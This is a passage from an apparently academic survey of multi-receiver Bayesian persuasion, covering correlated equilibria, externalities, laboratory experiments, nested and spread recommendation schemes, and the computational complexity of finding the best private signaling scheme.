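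The objection limits where the model applies. A depositor deciding whether to join a bank run doesn't have a fixed persuasion level, so the caps are wrong for her. The model fits best when people buy something for their own use at a fixed price. It is also a useful baseline, as in the middle row of the table, but its results don't automatically carry over to settings with externalities.

**Bayes correlated equilibrium.** Much of the general theory uses this concept, which Bergemann and Morris introduced. Suppose the sender recommends adoption to exactly the receivers in S with probability σ(S | state). Let g_i(S, state) be what receiver i gains by adopting rather than declining when the other members of S adopt. She obeys a recommendation to adopt if

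Σ Pr(state) × σ(S | state) × g_i(S, state) ≥ 0

where the sum covers all states and all sets S that include her. A similar condition, with the inequality reversed and the sum over sets that leave her out, makes her obey a recommendation to decline. A rule σ that satisfies both conditions for everyone is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. If g_i doesn't depend on S, the first condition reduces to p x_i g_i ≥ (1 − p) y_i l_i, from which the persuasion level came.

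The conditions are linear in σ, so the sender's problem is still a linear program. Bergemann and Morris show that a sender can bring about a rule in some equilibrium exactly when the rule satisfies these conditions. In the example of the investors who need each other, the scheme in which both invest with probability 2/3 satisfies them, but it also has an equilibrium in which neither invests. The usual theory assumes that the sender can choose which equilibrium the receivers play.

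Morris and colleagues instead assume that receivers play the worst equilibrium for the sender, the one with the fewest adopters. They study games in which one receiver's adoption never makes another less willing to adopt. The sender then needs a stronger condition, *sequential obedience*, which requires an order of receivers, possibly random, in which each one strictly prefers to adopt even if she expects only those before her to do so. Their result assumes that in at least one state everybody wants to adopt whatever the others do. The two investors have no such state, so neither is willing to adopt first.

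An example from Bergemann and Morris shows how much the choice of equilibrium can matter. Two firms each earn x if both invest, and a firm that invests alone loses 1. In a rare state, firm 1 earns x even if it invests alone. Only firm 1 knows when this state occurs. Suppose x = 0.5 and the rare state has probability 0.1. If the sender can choose the equilibrium, he says nothing and both firms always invest.

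If the firms play the worst equilibrium, the sender has to start from the rare state, where firm 1 is certain to invest. He gives firm 2 a signal that makes it just over 2/3 likely that firm 1 is in this position, which is enough for firm 2 to invest. In some ordinary cases, he gives firm 1 a signal that makes it just over 2/3 likely that firm 2 has received the earlier signal, so firm 1 invests there too. He can continue in this way, but each new case can be only about half as likely as the one before. The probabilities sum to 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + …, so both firms invest with probability just under 0.2, compared with 1 when the sender chooses the equilibrium.

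**Cases where the simpler results survive.** Arieli and Babichenko extend one of their own results to receivers with payoff externalities. If the sender's objective is supermodular, meaning that each extra adopter is worth more when there are already more adopters, the sender makes its recommendations to adopt as correlated as possible. The reason is easiest to see when receivers also gain from one another's adoption, because joint recommendations then benefit the sender directly and also loosen the receivers' constraints, as in the first row of the table. With negative externalities, joint recommendations still benefit the sender directly but tighten those constraints.

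Morris and colleagues reach a related conclusion for the worst equilibrium. The sender does best when either everybody adopts or nobody does, provided that his objective and the receivers' payoffs satisfy convexity conditions, which mainly require that the receivers not differ too much.

*Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality* (Dughmi, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2019) studies how to compute the best scheme when externalities are positive, meaning that one receiver's adoption can only raise another's gain from adopting. It considers a family of functions that includes both the sender's and the receivers' payoffs. If there is a fast way to find the set of receivers that maximizes any given function in the family, there is also a fast way to find the best scheme.

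Dughmi and colleagues also consider a sender who can pay receivers for following a recommendation, or charge them for it. If the payments must average out to zero, one of the best schemes recommends adoption in each state to the set of receivers that maximizes a weighted sum of the sender's payoff and the receivers' gains from obeying. A single number determines the weights. Payments sometimes let the sender do strictly better than any scheme without them. However, it is hard to imagine many people paying to follow advice, and Dughmi and colleagues call negative payments less natural.

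**Receivers who disobey together.** The results so far assume that each receiver decides alone whether to obey. Shaki and colleagues allow a group of up to d receivers to disobey together if every member gains. Suppose two rival firms each gain 1 by advertising and lose 2 if the other advertises. Each firm is better off advertising, whatever its rival does, so both obey a recommendation to advertise and each gets −1. If they could agree to disobey, neither would advertise and each would get 0.

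Like Bergemann and Morris's z, this externality doesn't change either firm's gain from advertising, so it is harmless until the firms can act together. Without any externalities, joint disobedience changes nothing, because anyone who gained by disobeying in a group would gain just as much by disobeying alone.

When groups of receivers can disobey together, the sender may need to send more than recommendations. Shaki and colleagues show that he may also need a *blocking profile*, which gives, for each possible joint deviation, the reason the group would not benefit from it. They sort receivers into a small number of types with identical payoffs. If the number of receivers who can deviate together is capped at a constant, the time needed to find the best scheme then grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Without such a cap, the problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect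 no fast method to solve every case.

Castiglioni and colleagues call problems with externalities "largely intractable even in very simple settings". They base this partly on Aviad Rubinstein's result about public signals in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Rubinstein showed that no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the best scheme in these games, unless P = NP. But Shaki and colleagues report the same kind of barrier for public signals without externalities, so Rubinstein's result is weak evidence that externalities make the problem harder.

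A result by Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden is more relevant to private schemes. They showed that finding the best correlated equilibrium is hard in many games with a compact description. A correlated equilibrium is a Bayes correlated equilibrium with no unknown state, so the sender has nothing to reveal and only coordinates the players. The difficulty therefore can't come from persuasion.

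Externalities can also make private schemes more fragile. Haghtalab and colleagues construct an example in which the sender cares only whether one receiver adopts. This would reduce to a single-receiver problem without externalities, but externalities can make the sender's loss from protecting the scheme against a leak arbitrarily large.

### Testing two interacting receivers in the laboratory

In *Persuading an audience*, Ziegler (2023) tested Bergemann and Morris's investment game in two experiments. In the first, 432 participants played as receivers, with a computer as the sender. Each played 60 rounds, with random rematching within groups of six. For some participants, investing was more attractive if the other person invested too (*strategic complements*), and for others it was less attractive (*strategic substitutes*). Ziegler also varied whether the signals were public or private and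 how often the sender recommended investment in the bad state.

The state was good half the time, and staying out always paid 170 points. Investing paid the following amounts:

| Game | Good, both invest | Good, alone | Bad, both invest | Bad, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 210 | 180 | 100 | 70 |
| Substitutes | 210 | 260 | 20 | 70 |

In one treatment of the game with complements, both receivers heard "invest" in every good case and in 48 percent of bad ones. A receiver who then invested could expect to gain about 4 points if the other also invested, but to lose about 26 if the other didn't. The game therefore had a second equilibrium in which nobody invested, as in the case of the two investors.

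That equilibrium was rare. With schemes of this strength, receivers in only 4 percent of groups invested, on average, in three or fewer of the 20 rounds. Across the persuasive schemes with complements, receivers invested 44 percent of the time, while the predicted rate if everyone obeyed was 64 percent. Ziegler attributes part of the shortfall to risk aversion and to receivers who changed their beliefs too little after a signal. These results give some support to the usual assumption that receivers play the sender's preferred equilibrium. But a lone investor still made a small profit in the good state, so the experiment did not test projects that fail unless everyone joins.

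Receivers also obeyed more often when obeying was worthwhile. They followed 78 to 90 percent of recommendations when theory predicted that they would always obey, and 66 percent when it did not.

The comparison of public and private signals fitted the theory less well. With complements, investment was 9 percentage points higher under public signals than under private ones, a difference in the direction theory predicted. With substitutes, theory predicted that private signals would raise investment by about 4 points, but there was no clear difference. Ziegler gives two explanations. Behavior was noisier with private signals, probably because receivers had to work out what the other person might have heard. People also invested less after privately receiving bad advice while the other person was told to stay out, but not after both had received bad advice together.

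Receivers affected each other in every treatment of Ziegler's experiment, so it doesn't test Arieli and Babichenko's model directly. Without externalities, the first problem should mostly disappear, since a receiver has no need to think about what others heard. The second might remain, because a buyer who resents getting worse advice than her neighbor has a payoff that depends on how the sender treats other people, even if the product is worth the same to her. The sender would then have less freedom to choose how signals are correlated than the model implies.

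Some of the 360 participants in the second experiment played as senders and earned 100 points for each receiver who invested. Senders chose public signals in 55 percent of rounds, and more often with complements than with substitutes. The median sender chose a scheme that left receivers almost no gain from obeying, as theory predicts for a sender who cares only about his own payoff. Senders who departed from this scheme tended to recommend investment too often, because they underestimated how many receivers would stop following their recommendations.

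## How the best recommendations are correlated

In the bad state, the sender can tell receiver i to adopt with probability at most a_i, her persuasion level. He must also choose which receivers to tell "adopt" together, and Bayes' rule does not restrict that choice. In *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions*, Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2023) prove, for any finite number of states and any number of actions, that the sender can combine any schemes he could use on each receiver alone, with any correlation within each state.

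People who share a prior can't disagree too often, but this limit comes from their individual signals. In an example from Arieli and colleagues, two states are equally likely, and each of two receivers gets a signal that matches the state with probability r. If r is 0.9, each receiver gets the wrong signal 10 percent of the time in either state, so even if the two are never wrong together, they get opposite signals only 20 percent of the time.

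Arieli and colleagues split the sender's problem into two stages. The sender first decides how often each receiver gets each signal in each state, and then how to correlate the signals within each state. With two states, two actions and a monotone objective, the first stage is easy because the sender loses nothing by persuading each receiver up to their full persuasion level. The best correlation then depends on whether an extra adopter is worth more or less to the sender when others adopt too.

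### Increasing and diminishing returns

An objective V is *supermodular* if each extra adopter is worth more, or at least no less, when there are already more adopters. Formally, take a set S of adopters, a larger set T that contains S, and a receiver i outside both. Then

V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ≤ V(T ∪ {i}) − V(T)

If the inequality is always reversed, V is *submodular*. *Designing Information in a Forest* (Zabarnyi, 2026) gives the example of a supplier who sells to managers of different business units. If the units serve complementary markets, sales to one may raise the value of sales to another, so returns increase, but they diminish if the markets overlap. For instance, a supplier might earn 1 from either of two units alone, but only 1.4 from both because they share customers.

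An objective is *anonymous* if it depends only on how many receivers adopt, so that V(S) = f(k) for every set S of k receivers. The receivers can still have different persuasion levels. To classify an anonymous objective, we only need to look at what each successive adopter adds:

| Sender's objective, with three receivers | First adopter | Second | Third | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs all three | 0 | 0 | 1 | Supermodular |
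| Seller with production cost 0.5 × √k | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.84 | Supermodular |
| Earns 1 per adopter | 1 | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Earns √k from k adopters | 1 | 0.41 | 0.32 | Submodular |
| Needs at least one | 1 | 0 | 0 | Submodular |
| Needs at least two | 0 | 1 | 0 | Neither |

The third row is an additive objective, for which correlation doesn't matter.

### Nested recommendations for supermodular objectives

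Arieli and Babichenko found that with increasing returns, the sender wants his "adopt" recommendations to coincide as much as possible. He can't always tell everyone the same thing, because the caps are higher for receivers who are easier to persuade.

He can get as close as the caps allow with a single random draw. When the state is bad, he draws a number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and tells receiver i to adopt if t is below a_i. This happens with probability a_i, so he uses every cap exactly. Number the receivers from the easiest to persuade to the hardest, so that a_1 ≥ a_2 ≥ … ≥ a_n, and set a_(n+1) = 0. Receivers 1 to j, and nobody else, hear "adopt" when t lies between a_(j+1) and a_j. The scheme is therefore:

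- recommend adoption to exactly the first j receivers with probability a_j − a_(j+1), for each j from 1 to n
- recommend adoption to nobody with probability 1 − a_1

The possible sets of adopters are nested, meaning each one contains all the smaller ones. For example, if receivers 1, 2 and 3 have persuasion levels of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, then all three hear "adopt" with probability 0.2, only receivers 1 and 2 with probability 0.3, only receiver 1 with probability 0.3, and nobody with probability 0.2.

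Nesting helps when the sender's objective is supermodular. Suppose a scheme sometimes recommends adoption to receivers 1 and 3 and sometimes to receiver 2 alone. The sender can take a probability of 0.1 from each of these two sets and give 0.1 each to the set of all three receivers and to the empty set. Every receiver still hears "adopt" as often as before. But receiver 2 now joins two other adopters in some cases where she used to adopt alone, and supermodularity means that her adoption adds at least as much to the sender's payoff when the others adopt too. Whenever a scheme uses two sets and neither contains the other, the sender can similarly move probability from them to their union and intersection.

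We can also prove directly that no scheme does better. Set V to 0 when nobody adopts, and let w_j be what receiver j adds when receivers 1 to j − 1 have already adopted:

w_j = V({1, …, j}) − V({1, …, j − 1})

Now build up any set S by adding its members in numerical order. When receiver j joins, the members already there are all among receivers 1 to j − 1. Since V is supermodular, she adds at most w_j. It follows that V(S) is at most the sum of w_i over the members of S. Taking the average over the sender's lottery, his expected payoff in the bad state is at most

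a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + … + a_n w_n

The nested scheme reaches this bound because it reaches every cap and uses only sets of the form {1, …, j}, for which V(S) equals the sum of the w_i. The proof doesn't require V to be anonymous, so the sender only needs to rank the receivers by persuasion level, even if some are worth more to him than others.

For the seller with falling costs, the bound is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.79 + 0.2 × 0.84, or about 0.96. The formula also gives the value of making a receiver slightly easier to persuade. Raising receiver 3's level by 0.1 would earn the seller an extra 0.084 in the bad state, compared with 0.05 for receiver 1. The increase is worth most for the buyer who is hardest to convince, because she buys only when the others do and her unit is the cheapest to produce.

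The seller doesn't always gain much from nesting. Haghtalab and colleagues use the same profit function with persuasion levels of 1, 0.5 and 0.001. The nested scheme recommends adoption to receiver 1 alone with probability 0.5, to receivers 1 and 2 with probability 0.499, and to all three with probability 0.001. It earns the seller about 0.9 in the bad state. Independent draws would earn almost exactly as much, because receiver 1 is always told to adopt and receiver 3 almost never is, which leaves little to correlate.

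Arieli and colleagues place the nested scheme in a wider theory by treating the second stage of the sender's problem as *optimal transport*, which means finding the best way to pair quantities whose separate distributions are fixed. When the objective is supermodular, the solution is *assortative matching*, which pairs the highest value of one quantity with the highest value of every other, the second highest with the second highest, and so on. Economists have known versions of this result for two quantities since Gary Becker's work in 1973. Assortative matching gives the nested scheme when actions are yes-or-no, and it also covers receivers whose actions vary by degree, such as workers who put in more effort the more promising they think a project is.

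Arieli and Babichenko extend their results to more than two states. If the objective is supermodular and the sender has chosen how often each receiver hears "adopt" in each state, nesting is still the best way to correlate the recommendations within each state. The order of the receivers may differ between states.

### Spreading recommendations for anonymous submodular objectives

With diminishing returns, the sender prefers a steady number of adopters to many on some occasions and none on others. If his objective is also anonymous, he wants this number to vary as little as possible. The average number is at most the sum of the persuasion levels, A = a_1 + … + a_n. In the three-receiver example, A is 1.5, so the steadiest outcome is one adopter half the time and two the other half.

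The sender can again use a single draw of t. In the nested scheme, each receiver hears "adopt" when t falls in an interval that starts at 0. To spread the recommendations, he instead starts each receiver's interval where the previous one ended and goes back to 0 whenever he reaches 1. Receiver 1 gets the interval from 0 to 0.8. Receiver 2 needs a length of 0.5, so she gets 0.8 to 1 and then 0 to 0.3. Receiver 3 gets 0.3 to 0.5.

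| Value of t | Probability | Nested: who hears "adopt" | Spread: who hears "adopt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.2 | Nobody | 2 |

The last column shows the earlier alternative to independent draws. This scheme uses every cap in full, and the same construction works for any list of persuasion levels. No receiver's interval is longer than 1, so it never overlaps itself. If k is the integer part of A, the intervals together go around k full times and then part of the way again, so they cover each value of t either k or k + 1 times.

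The proof that this is optimal uses the shape of f. Draw the straight line through the points (k, f(k)) and (k + 1, f(k + 1)). Because each extra adopter adds less than the one before, this line lies on or above f at every other whole number. The sender's expected payoff is therefore at most the expected height of the line, which is its height at the average number of adopters. That average is at most A, and the line doesn't slope downward because V is monotone. So no scheme earns more in the bad state than

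(k + 1 − A) × f(k) + (A − k) × f(k + 1)

The sender gets exactly this from a scheme that always produces k or k + 1 adopters and averages A. In the example, the maximum is 0.5 × f(1) + 0.5 × f(2). If A is a whole number, the number of adopters can stay fixed at A.

Arieli and colleagues apply a similar idea to receivers who have more than two actions. A manager has two workers, and the good and bad states of their project are equally likely. Each worker's effort is proportional to the probability she gives to the good state. In the bad state, the manager cares only about the effort of whoever works harder. If he says nothing, both workers believe that the state is good with probability 1/2. His best scheme sends both workers an encouraging signal in the good state. In the bad state, he picks one worker at random, tells her that the state is bad, and sends the other the encouraging signal.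 A worker who gets that signal believes that the state is good with probability 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, and at least one worker always holds this belief.

Without anonymity, the sender also has to consider which receivers adopt together. Suppose receivers 1 and 3 serve the same customers and receiver 2 serves different ones. The sender earns 1 if receiver 1 or receiver 3 adopts and another 1 if receiver 2 adopts. This objective is submodular. The spread scheme in the table earns 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 in the bad state, because receiver 3 adopts only when receiver 1 does. The sender could instead choose {1} with probability 0.4, {1, 2} with 0.4, {3} with 0.1 and {2, 3} with 0.1. One or two receivers still always adopt, but receiver 1 or receiver 3 is always among them, so the sender earns 1.5.

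With many receivers and many overlapping markets, it is much harder to keep the right receivers from getting the recommendation together. Babichenko and Barman conclude from a computational hardness result that submodular objectives in general have no formula like those for supermodular and anonymous submodular objectives.

### How much the correlation is worth

All the schemes in the next table use the same persuasion levels (0.8, 0.5 and 0.2) and average 1.5 adopters in the bad state.

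| In the bad state | Nested | Independent | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that nobody adopts | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Probability of exactly one adopter | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Probability of exactly two adopters | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Probability that all three adopt | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Expected profit, production cost 0.5 × √k | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Expected payoff, √k from k adopters | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.21 |

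A sender who needs all three receivers to adopt succeeds with probability 0.2 under nested recommendations and 0.08 under independent ones. He can't do better than 0.2, because receiver 3 hears "adopt" no more often than that. A sender who needs only one adopter succeeds with certainty if he spreads the recommendations, with probability 0.92 if he draws them independently, and with probability 0.8 if he nests them. Correlation matters much less to the seller with falling costs, because his objective is much less curved. Even the worst scheme for him, the spread one, lowers his profit in the bad state by only about 7 percent.

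An objective that is neither supermodular nor submodular may require a different scheme. In an example from Zabarnyi, the sender needs at least two of three receivers, whose persuasion levels are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. He always tells receiver 1 to adopt, and in the bad state he tosses a coin to choose between receivers 2 and 3. Exactly two receivers then adopt, so he always succeeds. But with levels of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the nested, independent and spread schemes all produce at least two adopters with probability 0.5. The sender could reach 0.7 by choosing {1, 2} with probability 0.5 and {1, 3} with probability 0.2.

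### When public or independent schemes are optimal

A sender may prefer a simpler scheme if it serves him just as well. He could use a public scheme, which tells everyone the same thing, or he could draw each receiver's recommendation independently once he knows the state. Arieli and Babichenko establish exactly when such schemes are optimal. For public schemes, they use tools from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups form and divide what they earn together.

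Suppose the sender loses something whenever even one receiver declines, and the lowest persuasion level, a_min, is below 1. To match the best private scheme, a public scheme must get everyone to adopt in the good state. A signal that never appears in the good state reveals that the state is bad, so nobody adopts after it. The best such scheme therefore announces "adopt" always in the good state and with probability a_min in the bad state, where the sender's payoff is a_min × V(everyone).

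No private scheme beats this if he can divide V(everyone) into shares, one per receiver and none negative, such that:

1. the members of every group S together get at least V(S)
2. only receivers with the lowest persuasion level get a positive share

Under any scheme, the sender's expected payoff is at most the sum of each receiver's share times the probability that she hears "adopt". Since only receivers with level a_min have positive shares, that sum is at most a_min × V(everyone). Conversely, if no such division exists, some private scheme does strictly better, by linear programming duality.

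In cooperative game theory, the divisions that satisfy the first condition form the *core*. If all receivers have the same persuasion level, the second condition has no effect, and a public scheme is optimal exactly when the core isn't empty. Every supermodular objective has a nonempty core, because the amounts w_1, …, w_n from the earlier proof form a division in it. Some other objectives do too. An anonymous objective has a nonempty core if the payoff per adopter is highest when everyone adopts. For example, payoffs of 0, 2 and 3 from one, two and three adopters meet this condition, although they aren't supermodular, since the third adopter adds less than the second. The condition fails when the sender needs only one adopter, because each receiver alone is worth as much as the whole group.

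The test is much harder to pass when persuasion levels are unequal. In the three-receiver example, receiver 3 would have to get all of V(everyone), so any group without her would have to be worth nothing. This is true for a sender who needs all three receivers, but not for the seller with falling costs, even though his objective is supermodular. His nested scheme sometimes recommends adoption to receivers 1 and 2 but not to receiver 3, which never happens when the product is good. If the recommendations were public, receivers 1 and 2 would then realize that the product was bad.

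Arieli and colleagues find that public signals also suffice with any number of states and actions, if the objective is supermodular and symmetric and all receivers respond to beliefs in the same way. Assortative matching then gives every receiver the same belief at the same time. They apply this to a public agency that provides a service, such as transport, in two markets at a fixed price. Serving one market costs the agency less when it also serves the other. In their worked example, demand rises steadily with perceived quality, and low quality costs a third as much to provide as high quality. If high quality is more likely, the agency should reveal nothing. Otherwise it should sometimes reveal that quality is low, and the rest of the time leave customers believing that high and low quality are equally likely. This avoids demand that is small but still expensive to serve.

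When every persuasion level is strictly between 0 and 1, independent draws are optimal only if the sender's objective V is additive, in which case they are as good as any others. Independent draws at these levels give every set of receivers a positive probability of being the set that hears "adopt". If V isn't additive, there are two sets S and T for which V(S) + V(T) differs from V(S ∪ T) + V(S ∩ T). The sender can then do better by moving a little probability from the less valuable pair to the more valuable one, which doesn't change how often any receiver hears "adopt". A receiver with a persuasion level of 1 doesn't affect the argument, because she always hears "adopt".

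Even so, independent draws are fairly safe when returns diminish. For any monotone submodular objective, they achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best expected payoff with the same marginals. Dughmi and Xu get this guarantee from a known bound on the *correlation gap*, the ratio between the best payoff and the payoff from independent draws. It holds whether or not the objective is anonymous, and the sender doesn't need to know the objective's exact form.

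Suppose the sender needs one adopter out of ten receivers, each with a persuasion level of 0.1. In the bad state, he succeeds with certainty if he spreads the recommendations, with probability 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65 if he draws them independently, and with probability 0.1 if he nests them. Independent recommendations have no such guarantee when the objective is supermodular. If he needs all ten receivers and each has a persuasion level of 0.5, nested recommendations succeed half the time in the bad state, while independent ones succeed less than once in a thousand times.

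## Computing the best private scheme

The nested and spread schemes cover only some objectives. For others, such as getting at least two of three receivers to adopt, the sender has to compute his best scheme by choosing a probability for each set of receivers. With n receivers there are 2^n sets, so 60 receivers require more than 10^18 probabilities, too many to list in practice.

Computer scientists call a method fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Whether the sender has such a method depends on V.

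### The concave closure

Babichenko and Barman write V⁺(a) for the concave closure of V at the persuasion levels a = (a_1, …, a_n). With two states, V⁺(a) is the sender's best payoff in the bad state.

With two receivers, we can picture V⁺ as a sheet stretched over the four corners of a square. For the supplier who earns 1 from either of two business units but only 1.4 from both, the corners have heights 0, 1, 1 and 1.4. Above the center of the square, where both levels are 0.5, the line joining the two corners with one adopter has height 1, and the line joining the "nobody" and "both" corners has height 0.7. The sheet follows the higher line, so V⁺(0.5, 0.5) = 1.

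Babichenko and Barman prove that computing V⁺ and computing the sender's best scheme are equally hard, even if an approximate answer is enough. If a lottery earns 90 percent of V⁺, the full scheme earns at least 90 percent of the best total payoff, because the sender loses nothing in the good state. For the other direction, they turn any V and any list of levels a_i into a persuasion problem in which the good state is so rare that its payoff hardly counts. They keep each receiver's level at a_i by making her gain from a good product very large. A nearly optimal scheme for this problem gives a nearly optimal lottery for V⁺.

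The sender can achieve the best result using at most n + 1 sets in the bad state, because a linear program that has a best solution always has one with no more positive variables than constraints. With 60 receivers, 61 sets are enough, but finding them among the 10^18 possible sets is hard.

### A price for each receiver's trust

Dughmi and Xu solve this problem for any number of states by looking at the linear program's *dual*, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Let p(θ) be the prior probability of state θ, and let u_i(θ) be what receiver i gains by adopting rather than declining in that state, which is negative if she loses. The sender's payoff V_θ may depend on the state. He chooses φ(θ, S), the probability of recommending adoption to exactly the receivers in S when the state is θ:

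maximize Σ p(θ) φ(θ, S) V_θ(S) over all states θ and sets S

subject to Σ p(θ) u_i(θ) x_i(θ) ≥ 0 for each receiver i

and Σ φ(θ, S) = 1 for each state θ, with every φ(θ, S) ≥ 0

Here x_i(θ) is the total probability, in state θ, of the sets that contain receiver i. The first constraint makes her willing to adopt when told to.

The dual gives each receiver a price c_i ≥ 0. Once we eliminate some intermediate variables from Dughmi and Xu's version, it is

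minimize Σ y(θ) over all states θ

subject to y(θ) ≥ p(θ) × [V_θ(S) + Σ c_i u_i(θ)] for every state θ and every set S

where the sum in brackets covers the receivers in S. The price c_i measures how much the sender values receiver i's trust. When he recommends adoption to her in a state where she gains, he earns credit at that price, and when he recommends it in a state where she loses, he pays.

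Any prices give an upper bound on the sender's payoff. Under a persuasive scheme, each receiver's credits are at least as large as her charges, so adding the credits to the sender's payoff and subtracting the charges can't lower it. The result is at most Σ y(θ), the amount he would get by picking the best set in each state at those prices. The lowest such bound equals his optimal payoff.

Take again the buyer who gains 1 from a good product, loses 1 from a mediocre one and loses 2 from a terrible one, when all three are equally likely. The seller earns 3 on the sale of a terrible product and 1 on any other sale. If he puts a weight of c on the buyer's payoff, a sale is worth 1 + c to him if the product is good, 1 − c if it is mediocre and 3 − 2c if it is terrible. The best weight is 1.5. A mediocre sale is then worth −0.5, so he never recommends a mediocre product. A terrible sale is worth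 exactly 0, so he is willing to recommend some terrible products. The buyer will follow his recommendations if he recommends every good product and up to half of the terrible ones, so he earns (1 + 1.5)/3, or about 0.83 per product. If he earned 1 on every sale, he would recommend the mediocre products instead of the terrible ones, because the buyer loses twice as much on a terrible product.

### When a fast method exists

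The dual has few variables but a constraint for every state and every set. The *ellipsoid method* can solve a linear program without listing its constraints. At each step it tests a candidate solution, and it needs only a procedure that finds a constraint the candidate violates, if there is one. For given values of the c_i, that means finding, in each state, the set S that maximizes V_θ(S) + Σ c_i u_i(θ), which is the sender's objective plus an additive function.

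Dughmi and Xu prove that the link runs both ways. Take any family of monotone objectives, such as all the supermodular ones. There is a polynomial-time method for finding the best private scheme for every objective in the family if and only if there is one for finding the set S that maximizes

V(S) + Σ w_i, summed over the receivers in S

for every V in the family and any weights w_i, positive or negative.

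The proof of the "only if" part assumes a fast method for finding schemes and uses it to maximize V plus an additive function. It starts with problems that have two equally likely states, in which receiver i gains 1 from a good product and loses 1/a_i from a bad one. Solving these gives V⁺ at any list of levels, and therefore the optimum of its dual. By a standard theorem, a method for optimizing over a region also yields a test of whether a point lies inside it. The proof uses this test in a binary search for the maximum of V(S) + Σ w_i. At a value just below the maximum, the test returns a violated constraint, which identifies the best set.

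Since this argument uses only two states, a fast method for all two-state problems in a family gives a fast method for any number of states, although the running time still grows with the number of states.

The ellipsoid method is slow in practice, but a sender can use the same idea with ordinary software. He starts with a few sets, finds the best lottery over them and its prices, adds the set that looks best at those prices, and repeats. Here is the calculation for a sender who needs at least two of three receivers, with persuasion levels of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2:

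| Round | Sets in use | Success rate in the bad state | Prices of receivers 1, 2 and 3 | Best set to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody, {1, 2, 3} | 0.2 | 0, 0, 1 | {1, 2}, worth 1 |
| 2 | The same and {1, 2} | 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | {1, 3}, worth 1 |
| 3 | The same and {1, 3} | 0.7 | 0, 1, 1 | None worth more than 0 |

In round 3, the dual values of any two receivers sum to at least 1, the sender's payoff from that pair. This proves that 0.7 is the most he can get, and he found it without considering the other four sets.

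**Supermodular objectives.** A supermodular function plus an additive one is still supermodular, and fast methods for maximizing such functions have existed for decades. By the equivalence, the sender can compute his best private scheme with any number of states. With two states he doesn't need these methods, because a formula gives the nested scheme. With more, he still nests the recommendations within each state, but he has to compute how often to recommend the action to each receiver in each state without losing that receiver's trust.

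If V is anonymous, meaning that it depends only on the number of adopters, the best set of size k consists of the k receivers with the highest weights. The sender finds this set for each k from 0 to n and compares the n + 1 totals. This works for any anonymous objective, including one with thresholds or jumps.

Babichenko and Barman had already solved the anonymous case for two states by a different route. They use a formula by Arieli and Babichenko for the highest probability with which exactly k receivers can adopt in the bad state. With the levels in descending order, it is the smallest of the values

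(a_(m+1) + … + a_n) / (k − m), for m = 0, 1, …, k − 1

or 1 if they are all larger. The reason is that any set of k receivers has at least k − m members outside the m who are easiest to persuade. For k = 2 in the example, m = 0 gives 1.5/2 = 0.75 and m = 1 gives 0.7/1 = 0.7, so the limit is again 0.7.

For a general anonymous objective, the sender splits each receiver's persuasion level into n parts, one for each possible number of adopters, and applies the formula to each group of parts. The formula becomes a set of linear constraints if the parts in every group have the same order as the original levels, and Babichenko and Barman prove that some optimal split has this property. The result is a linear program with about n² variables, so twenty receivers need 420 variables instead of more than a million.

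**Unknown priors.** These methods require a list of all the states with their probabilities. Dughmi and Xu also consider a sender who can only draw random examples from the prior, such as a platform with records of past products. When a new product arrives, he draws a sample, adds the new product to it, and solves the linear program as if the sample were the whole prior. His payoff is close to the best possible, but receivers may lose a small amount by obeying. No method based on samples can entirely avoid this loss, which could be a problem for a sender who uses every cap in full.

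### Diminishing returns

The equivalence also explains why submodular objectives are hard. Suppose each receiver has a group of followers, the groups overlap, and the sender earns 1 for every person who follows at least one adopter. If each receiver has a price of 0.5, the sender should reach everybody, since adding a receiver who reaches someone new earns at least 1 for a price of 0.5. Reaching everybody with as few receivers as possible is the *set cover* problem, which is NP-hard.

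Babichenko and Barman give a polynomial-time method that still guarantees the sender at least 1 − 1/e − ε of the best payoff, or about 63 percent, for any small ε the sender chooses. They first set aside the receivers with persuasion levels below 1/n², each of whom gets a recommendation only when no one else does. They then round all probabilities to multiples of 1/(n⁴(n + 1)), so that a lottery becomes a table with n⁴(n + 1) equally likely rows. Each row names a set of adopters, and receiver i may appear in at most a fraction a_i of the rows. Filling in the table means maximizing a submodular function when each item has a quota, a standard problem for which Gruia Calinescu and colleagues had found a method that achieves 1 − 1/e of the optimum.

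The table in the proof has polynomial size but can still be large. With twenty receivers it has 3.36 million rows, although there are only about a million sets of receivers. The table becomes shorter than the list of sets at 23 receivers.

No polynomial-time method can guarantee a larger share unless P = NP. To show this, Babichenko and Barman adapt a result by Subhash Khot and colleagues about dividing goods among m bidders whose values for bundles are submodular. When all the bidders have the same values, each good can be treated as a receiver with a persuasion level of 1/m. Any division of the goods then gives a lottery in which the sender picks a bidder at random and recommends adoption to the receivers in that bidder's bundle. Each receiver belongs to one bundle, so she hears "adopt" with probability 1/m. Some lotteries don't come from a division, so Babichenko and Barman have to rework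 the original proof, and they only sketch how.

According to *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities*, getting arbitrarily close to the best private payoff for submodular objectives remains NP-hard even if receivers follow a recommendation whenever the other action is at most slightly better.

### Independent signals and the correlation gap

With two states, the sender can reach the same 63 percent with almost no computation by drawing each receiver's recommendation in the bad state independently, at that receiver's full persuasion level.

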